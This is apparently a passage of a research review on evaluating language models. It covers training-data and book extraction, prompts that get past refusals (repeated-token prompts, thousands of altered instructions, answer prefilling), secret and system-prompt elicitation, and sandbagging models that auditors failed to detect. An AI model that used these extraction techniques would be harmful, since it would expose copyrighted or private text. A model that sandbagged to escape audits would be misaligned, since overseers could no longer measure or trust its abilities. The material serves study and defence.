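| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 95 | 89.0% | 49.2% | 138 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 96 | 83.8% | 61.6% | 145 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.7% | 23.1% | 94 | 89.0% | 30.3% | 119 |

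GPT-5 hardly ever noticed that an illusion had changed. It also missed about half of the differences when no illusion was present, so poor vision or a habit of answering "same" explains part of the failure. Sun and colleagues allow for this by dividing one fall by the other:

illusion multiplier = (91.7 − 4.5) / (96.6 − 52.2) = 1.97.

They read a value well above 1 as "memory override", meaning that the model answers from memory instead of from what it sees. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1.01, which they describe as competition between memory and perception. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.23, and they conclude that it relies mainly on perception.

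The sums suggest a different reading of Haiku's result. If a model ignored the relevant detail and answered "same" to a fixed share of images, its scores on the originals and the altered versions would add up to 100, whatever the share. For example, a model that answered "same" 90% of the time would score 90% on the originals and 10% on the altered versions. On the illusions, all five models' sums are close to 100, but slightly lower because some of their paired answers contradicted each other. On average, then, Haiku was no better than GPT-5 at telling an altered illusion from an original, but it answered "different" more often.

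Some results differ from the averages. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, viewers compare the lengths of two lines with arrowheads. Sun and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-235B and GPT-5 both got all of the originals right, but Qwen got 99% of the altered versions right and GPT-5 got 1%. However, Qwen noticed only 32% of the differences once the arrowheads were removed, so it may not have been comparing the lines directly.

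Sun and colleagues also told models to ignore prior knowledge and judge only what they saw. On the size illusions, this instruction mainly switched GPT-5's usual answer from "same" to "different". Its accuracy rose from 2% to 66% on altered images but fell from 98% to 14% on the originals, so the sum dropped from 100 to 80. Sun and colleagues take the rise on altered images as proof that GPT-5 could see the differences all along, but the lower sum doesn't support that interpretation.

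There is still good evidence that GPT-5 was recalling the standard answer. Without any special instruction, it detected 60% of the size differences in the controls but only 2% in the illusions. If the surrounding pattern had fooled GPT-5 as it fools people, the model should have called equal circles unequal, but it nearly always called them equal. It probably recalled a general fact about such illusions rather than a stored copy of the image, because the test images were newly generated versions with different colours and other irrelevant details.

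GPT-5's accuracy on the controls fell from about 70% to 25% as the researchers made the alterations stronger, although a bigger difference should be easier to see. This is hard to explain, and until someone does, the size of the gap between illusions and controls is less trustworthy than the finding that there is a gap.

### The same puzzles as numbers and as pictures

The same puzzle can be a very different task for a model as text than as an image. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, such as removing the top and bottom objects. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

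The researchers gave the puzzles to models once as pictures and once as text in which a digit from 0 to 9 stood for each colour. In both cases the model had to answer with a grid of digits and state its rule in words. The table shows how often the answer grid was exactly right. The last column shows how often the model stated the rule the puzzle's designers intended, whether or not its grid was right.

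| Solver | Digits | Picture | Picture, with Python | Picture, with Python: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| People | – | 73% | – | – |

Accuracy alone is misleading both for digits, where o3 appears to reason slightly better than people, and for pictures, where it appears to hardly reason at all. With pictures, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often misjudged the grid's size, and o3 improved a lot when it could run image-processing code in Python. Much of the failure therefore came from reading the picture or writing out the answer, as in a failed decoding check.

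When colours were written as digits, about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or that the designers hadn't intended. In the puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size and then by the number that stood for their colour. The rule fitted the examples but failed on the new grid. Colours have no natural order, so the digits added a pattern that isn't in the picture.

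For people, the figure was about 7%, but for another 19% of their correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these had been shortcuts, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the real difference could be a good deal smaller than 20 points. People also saw only pictures, and they might have found number patterns too if they had worked from digits.

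Beger and colleagues checked whether the models' stated rules matched the grids that came with them, and over 90% did. This makes the rules useful evidence of how a model reached its answer, although the model could still have found the answer in one way and described another.

A smaller change, also tested on GPT-5.2, replaced each digit with a symbol such as "?" or "&". The tests used two sets of harder puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and each test was run twice.

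| Puzzle set | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% |

Beger and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 had trained too closely on the usual digits. The drops in score are larger than the differences between most repeated runs, so the symbols clearly mattered. But strange symbols can also lower a model's score because they are harder to keep track of, as with respelled languages and renamed planning actions. Using the same digits but assigning the colours to different ones would help to separate the two explanations, because a model that knew only the usual assignment should score lower even though every symbol was familiar.

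### Coloured words and refusals

The colour of text in an image can also affect how a model interprets the words. In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) showed four small open models pictures of short sentences that mixed praise and criticism. The models labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative, scored as +1, 0 or −1. Changing the colour of the positive or negative words raised Qwen2-VL-7B's average score by up to 0.42 or lowered it by up to 0.48. The largest shift in one of the two LLaVA models was 0.03.

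These results were selected as the most extreme from 36 colour schemes. The sentences were also deliberately ambiguous, since a system that is "excellent" but has "terrible" design could reasonably get any of the three labels. On longer sentences with all the praise in one half and all the criticism in the other, Qwen2-VL-7B based its label on the second half, and colour had no effect.

If colour can change a model's judgement about praise, it might also change a borderline decision to refuse. Mismatched generalisation is another reason to expect gaps in refusals, because a developer may have trained a model to refuse typed requests but not the same words in an unusual image. However, none of the image studies above measured refusals, and a shift in sentiment labels is weak evidence that refusals would shift too. A proper test would need the same controls as a cipher test, including matched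 harmless images and a decoding check.

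## Can an unusual prompt bring out text or abilities that a model normally keeps back?

Unusual prompts have sometimes made chat models reproduce passages from their training data and reveal secrets that researchers had trained them to keep. They have been much less reliable at exposing hidden abilities, which a small amount of extra training usually brings out better. The tester also needs a way to confirm that the output is genuine, because a model given an unusual prompt may make something up.

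### Training text from ChatGPT

Extraction gets a model to reproduce text from its training data, whereas tests for leaked benchmarks look for indirect signs that a model has seen a text. Extraction is fairly easy with a model that has had only pretraining, because it will continue almost any scrap of writing. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) began by measuring how often nine open models with public training data reproduced that data. They generated a billion tokens from each model and looked for runs of at least 50 tokens that appeared word for word in its training data. These runs made up 0.16% to 1.4% of the output.

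The researchers set the minimum match length at 50 tokens to make chance matches very unlikely. They had compared a large training set with news articles written after its creation and found no shared run longer than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations, so they doubled that number. They also excluded repetitive strings such as lists of numbers.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a version of ChatGPT. OpenAI had not published its training data, so they combined four public collections of web text into a nine-terabyte substitute and searched it for the model's output. When they gave the model random scraps of text to continue, only 0.02% of its output matched text in the substitute, compared with 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that isn't conversational. Chat training seemed to have nearly stopped the model from copying its training data.

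Researchers found an odd, repetitive prompt that made ChatGPT drift into unrelated text, some of it copied from the web. Memorised text made up around 3% of the output, about 150 times the usual rate. For $200, they collected more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, the longest over 4,000 characters.

They had barely begun to exhaust the supply. By a standard statistical rule, the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next memorised passage will be a new one is roughly

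number of passages seen exactly once / total number of sightings.

More than 93% of the passages had come up only once, so most further finds would also have been new. The researchers extrapolated from this to at least 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences, a figure they consider much too low.

Nobody knows exactly why the prompt worked. During pretraining, developers string documents together with a marker between them, and the model learns to start afresh after each marker. When Nasr and colleagues repeated one token many times to Llama 7B, the model's internal activity became similar to that at the start of a document. If the same thing happened in ChatGPT, the prompt returned it to a situation from pretraining that its chat training had hardly covered. But Llama 7B did not emit training data when its activity changed in this way, and the prompt failed on the other commercial models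 the researchers tried. They told OpenAI about the problem and waited 90 days before publishing.

The experiment also shows that asking ChatGPT to complete known passages can greatly underestimate how much it has memorised. The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had reproduced, gave the model everything except the last 50 tokens, and asked for the rest. It supplied the exact ending in 3.5% of cases, although it had already produced all of those endings under the odd prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct did so in 75%.

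Random sampling also misses much of the text a model can reproduce. GPT-Neo 6B could complete 5,010 passages from one test set when given their true beginnings. Hundreds of billions of tokens of random sampling recovered only 1,799 of those, along with 618 that the model had not completed from their beginnings.

### Copying out whole books

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover complete books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short passage from the beginning of a book and asked it to continue. If the reply was close enough to the real text, they kept asking for more, without supplying any more of the book themselves.

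Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers made random changes to the spelling, capitals and word order of the instruction and tried again, up to 10,000 times per book.

A reply of several thousand words rarely matches a book perfectly, so an exact comparison would miss most of the copying. The researchers instead measured near-verbatim text:

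1. They find every run of words that the output and the book share, in the same order.
2. They join runs separated by no more than two words, then discard anything shorter than 20 words.
3. They join the remaining runs if they are no more than ten words apart, then discard anything shorter than 100 words.

The score is the number of matching words in the surviving passages divided by the number of words in the book. These are the best results for the first Harry Potter novel:

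| Model | Altered instructions needed | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 |

The table doesn't rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. The books are also far from typical, since the researchers mostly chose titles that an earlier study found Llama 3.1 70B had heavily memorised. Even so, most of their attempts recovered 10% or less.

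GPT-4.1 may have memorised more of the novel than its 4% score suggests. It refused to continue after the first chapter, and the researchers found that starting from a later chapter could bring out different text. They also noticed that GPT-4.1 could refuse a request and later accept the same one. Some of the success after thousands of altered instructions may therefore have come from the number of attempts rather than the alterations.

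As a control, the researchers used a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training data for all four models ended. None could continue its opening accurately. One novel is a small control, but coincidence is unlikely to explain passages of several thousand matching words.

### Disclosure or invention?

GPT-4.1's attempt at *A Game of Thrones* shows why the match has to be so strict. The model wrote a scene with the right characters, setting and enemy, and someone who remembered the book only vaguely might have taken it for the original. However, no passage of 100 words matched, and the score was 0%. GPT-4.1 had evidently learned the story, but in this run it wrote its own version.

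Short facts are harder to check than long passages because something like a phone number is too short for a 50-token match. Nasr and colleagues searched 15,000 ChatGPT outputs for apparent personal details, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and looked each one up in their web collection. Of the outputs that seemed to contain such details, 85.8% had details that appeared in the collection.

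The other 14% may be invented, but some are probably real details missing from the collection. The researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs and found memorised text in 150, while the automatic comparison had found it in only 70. A match is therefore good evidence that the model has disclosed something, but without one it remains unclear whether the text is real or invented, however fluent or confident the model sounds.

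### Secrets that researchers planted

It is much easier to check an answer if the tester chose the secret. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while refusing to reveal it:

- A version of Gemma 2 9B gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- Another version of Gemma 2 9B gives advice suited to a man or to a woman, but denies knowing the user's gender.
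- A version of Llama 3.3 70B follows an instruction written in Base64, but won't reveal what it says.

The researchers first confirmed that the models had learned their secrets. For example, when they asked the first model for a hint about any word it liked, it consistently hinted at the secret word. They then gave the results of each elicitation method to a smaller language model, the auditor, and had it guess the secret.

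| Method | Gender and Base64 instruction | Secret word |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the start of the model's answer | Over 90% success | Mostly failed |
| Having the model write the user's next message | Over 90% success | Mostly failed |
| Showing many examples of an assistant giving secrets away | Failed | Failed |
| Adding random noise to the activations | Little effect | Little effect |
| Reading words or concepts from the activations | Some improvement | Mostly failed |

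Supplying the start of the answer works because a language model continues the text it is given. If the reply already begins to reveal the secret, the model can no longer open with its usual refusal. Having the model write the user's message may also avoid the refusal, because the researchers had trained it to keep the secret only in the assistant's replies.

Success depended heavily on the exact wording of the answer opening. On the gender secret, ten openings produced success rates from 45% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. A tester who tried only one of the weaker openings could easily conclude that the model had no information about the secret. The researchers used separate test questions to choose the best opening, so this choice shouldn't have inflated their final result.

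The secret word was hard to extract for a different reason. When the researchers supplied the start of the answer, the model rarely refused, but it usually gave a wrong word, such as "secret". They then tried 20 other languages. The model kept refusing when they asked it to give the word in another language, and also when they wrote the question itself in that language. It revealed the word far more often when they asked for it in another language and also supplied the start of the answer.

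Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the model had learned both to refuse and never to produce the English token "gold". Supplying the start of the answer got past the refusal but left the English word blocked. Asking for a translation allowed an unblocked word, such as the Spanish "oro", but didn't overcome the refusal. While the model gave hints, its internal activity included the word for "gold" in several languages, which fits this explanation. The researchers think the block on "gold" is a side effect of how they trained this particular model, so combining the two methods may not work as well on other models.

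Wrong words like these could also mislead someone auditing a real model. The researchers knew that "secret" was the wrong answer only because they had planted the right one. An outside auditor would have seen the model stop refusing and name a word, which looks the same whether the word is right or wrong.

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) gives weaker evidence about the effect of language. It put a secret in the instructions that a developer gives a model before the conversation starts, and told the model to protect it. Of 363 models in a public catalogue, 296 revealed the secret, as did four later additions. In 170 of those 300 cases, the successful attempt involved a language other than English, most often French, but this doesn't show that attempts in English would have failed. According to the paper, a model that didn't reveal its secret wasn't necessarily secure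 either.

### Abilities behind a password

Almost any model does better with some prompts than with others, so "hidden ability" needs a definition. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish three cases. A model exhibits a capability if it performs well on a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it perform well. The capability is hidden from a tester who doesn't know such a prompt.

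A reasonable prompt can't supply the ability being tested. For example, it can tell a model to act as a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. By this definition, a failed prompt can't show that the ability is missing, since another might work.

To study this under controlled conditions, the researchers trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password, mainly by fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). On tasks that need long answers, such as programming, one correct example was often enough to recover most of the lost performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information.

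A single example can hardly teach a model to program, so the model must already have had most of the recovered skill. Examples that were often wrong, or that the model couldn't imitate well, recovered less of the skill.

### An audit with real auditors

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team from the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, or performing below their real ability on a test. The other three were harmless, though two had odd habits meant to look suspicious. A second team, the auditors, had a limited time to work out which models were sandbagging.

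In the first round, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, change the prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, they had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. The table shows how confident they were that each model was sandbagging. A judgment counted as correct if their confidence was at least 90% for a sandbagger or no more than 50% for a harmless model.

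| Model | Truth | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The auditors judged one model correctly in the first round and two in the second. After the first round, they even said Cedar was the only model they would be confident releasing. They may have exaggerated some of their figures to meet the rules of the game, but their verdicts were still poor.

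The auditors tried worked examples and sixteen other instructions, including Bible verses, hoping that a sandbagger would improve much more than a harmless model. Oak improved by 8 points on the hacking challenges, but Cedar gained less than Yew, an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing. Many prompts helped harmless models at least as much as sandbaggers, and different models responded to different prompts, so the auditors never found a reliable way to tell whether an improvement was a sign of sandbagging.

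Yet a very small change to the input, one that left its content the same, would have exposed Oak. Its "password" was the indentation of the list of available tools. Oak underperformed with the usual four spaces and performed normally with two, scoring 13 points higher. The auditors could alter any part of the input, but they had no reason to think that the number of spaces mattered.

Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the task worked far better. It restored Cedar's full performance, which is how the auditors caught it. The researchers later found that it would also have exposed Oak, but the auditors had run out of time before trying it on the hacking challenges.

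The size of a recovery is easier to judge as a share of the ability withheld:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − sandbagging score) / (full score − sandbagging score).

A share of 1 means that the method recovered all of the hidden performance. Fine-tuning raised Oak's score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13, so the share was 35/13, or 2.7. Fine-tuning must also have improved Oak in ways other than removing the sandbagging. It improved harmless models too, raising Baobab's score on graduate science questions by 10 points. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning for removing possible sandbagging before a test, but are more cautious about using it to prove that a model was sandbagging.

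Later methods still change the model more than the prompt. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) set one component of a model's internal activity to the level it has when the model performs honestly. Across eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the missing performance, about the same as fine-tuning. Accuracy barely changed until the component crossed a threshold. A similar threshold in Cedar could explain why so many prompts had so little effect, though that is a guess.

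*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) still describes fine-tuning as the most widely adopted approach. The comparison is somewhat unfair to prompts, because researchers trained these models specifically to underperform on prompts without the password. It may also make fine-tuning look more effective than it is. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms because of its own goals or reasoning.

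### Knowledge that a model was trained to forget

Developers sometimes train a model to forget particular material, a process called unlearning. If the model has only learned not to produce that material in English, asking in another language may bring it out.

*Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) reports tests on models that were taught the same material in several languages, then made to unlearn it using only English. In one set of results, the model's retention scores, out of a maximum of 1, were 0.87 in English, 0.98 in German and Russian, and 1.00 in Chinese and Korean. The model retained nearly everything in the other languages, but it hadn't lost much in English either. Because it had also studied the material in Korean, it may have kept a Korean version that the English unlearning didn't affect.

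*Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) avoids that second problem by testing in held-out languages, which are used neither to teach the material nor to remove it. A correct answer in a held-out language must draw on knowledge that spread from another language, unless the model guessed. *μ²-Bench* (2026) also tests held-out languages. LingTea, an unlearning method designed for multilingual models, beat its strongest rival by an average of 15.0 in the training languages and 27.9 in the held-out ones, which suggests that ordinary methods transfer poorly to new languages. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in earlier work, where unlearning in English usually had a limited effect in other languages.

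*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that the effect of unlearning in one language on another depends on how closely the two are related, whether they share a script and how much of each was in the pretraining data. Even unlearning in a weaker language could remove a good deal of information from a stronger one.

That paper also has the best evidence that the knowledge survives. The researchers compared the models' internal activity before and after unlearning to find the direction in which it had shifted. Steering the activity along that direction restored much of the knowledge in several languages, without retraining on the deleted material. One direction could hardly contain all the individual facts, so they must still have been in the model.

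A wrong answer in another language is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because the model may never have been able to answer in that language. The tester needs the model's score in that language from before unlearning, and the score of a model that never learned the material, to account for guessing.

### When an ability comes before the prompt that reaches it

A model can have a hidden ability even if no one trained it to hide one. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small image generators on coloured shapes. One generator's training images showed large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. The researchers then asked it for a small blue circle, a combination not in those images.

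They followed the model's progress in what they call concept space, where each axis stands for one property. Here the axes are colour and size, so a picture's position shows how blue and how small its circle is. Early in training, a request for a small blue circle produced a picture close to one of the familiar combinations. Later, the model's path through concept space turned sharply towards the position of a small blue circle.

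Around the time of that turn, the generator could already produce the new combination if the researchers changed its internal representations directly, but the ordinary prompt still failed. With more training, the prompt worked too. The generator had apparently learned to vary colour and size separately before it learned to connect the prompt to that ability.

The researchers suggest that larger generative models may acquire abilities in the same order, but their main evidence comes from tiny pictures of simple shapes. They also reached the ability by altering the model's internal activity, so the study doesn't show that a cleverly worded prompt would have worked. It does show that a prompt can fail to bring out an ability without any concealment, so an auditor who finds an ability that ordinary prompts don't reach shouldn't assume that the model or its developer was hiding it.

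### Secrets that nobody planted for the test

Planted secrets may be easier to find than real ones, or may just be different. In an early version of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their three kinds of model on little besides the secret. This left such strong traces in the models' activity that methods for reading that activity looked unrealistically effective, so the researchers retrained the models with plenty of unrelated conversation mixed in. They also told the auditor what kind of secret to look for. Someone examining a commercial model wouldn't know whether to look for a word, an instruction or a belief about the user, or whether there was anything to find.

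*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) examines a more natural case. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misstate certain political facts, such as those about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The Qwen3 models often give false answers on these subjects but occasionally give correct ones, so they evidently have some of the knowledge.

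The researchers had GPT-5.2 generate 960 questions and chose 90 for the test from those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. To check the answers, they collected more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each fact had to appear in at least three of that model's 20 answers and pass a check by a second model. These facts are less certain than a planted secret, since both models could make the same mistake, but they don't depend on the censored model's own answers.

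Only some of the methods that worked on the planted secrets worked here. Supplying the start of the answer again brought out more facts. Having the model write the user's next message, which had succeeded more than 90% of the time on two of the planted secrets, now made the answers less honest than asking normally. Qwen3-32B usually wrote an assistant's reply after the user's message, and that reply was still censored. An auditor who chose a method based only on the planted secrets could have picked one that made the answers less honest.

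One of the best methods left out the markers that normally separate the user's messages from the model's, so that the model just continued a piece of text. Its success fits the idea that developers had trained the censorship mainly into ordinary conversations. But the text also presented the answer as coming from an unbiased source. Without a version that kept the markers and included the same framing, the improvement can't be credited to the change of format alone.

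Another good method was to put 16 questions with truthful answers before the sensitive one. Ordinary conversations that had nothing to do with truthfulness also helped, so much of the effect may have come from filling the prompt with other material. Both methods worked on larger models too, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B.

Fine-tuning was again among the strongest methods. The smaller Qwen model gave 26% of the facts correctly over ten answers per question. After training on examples that encouraged honesty in general, it gave 73%. None of the examples concerned the censored topics, so the additional facts must already have been in the model.

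No method removed all the false statements. Without conversation markers, the model sometimes gave the true account and then added falsehoods as examples of what a censored system would claim. An auditor who already knew the history could tell the two apart, but one looking for an undocumented secret would need another check, such as asking the censored model to judge its own answers as if another model had written them. In this study, that worked nearly as well as using an uncensored judge, but the researchers knew this only because they had a list of the facts.
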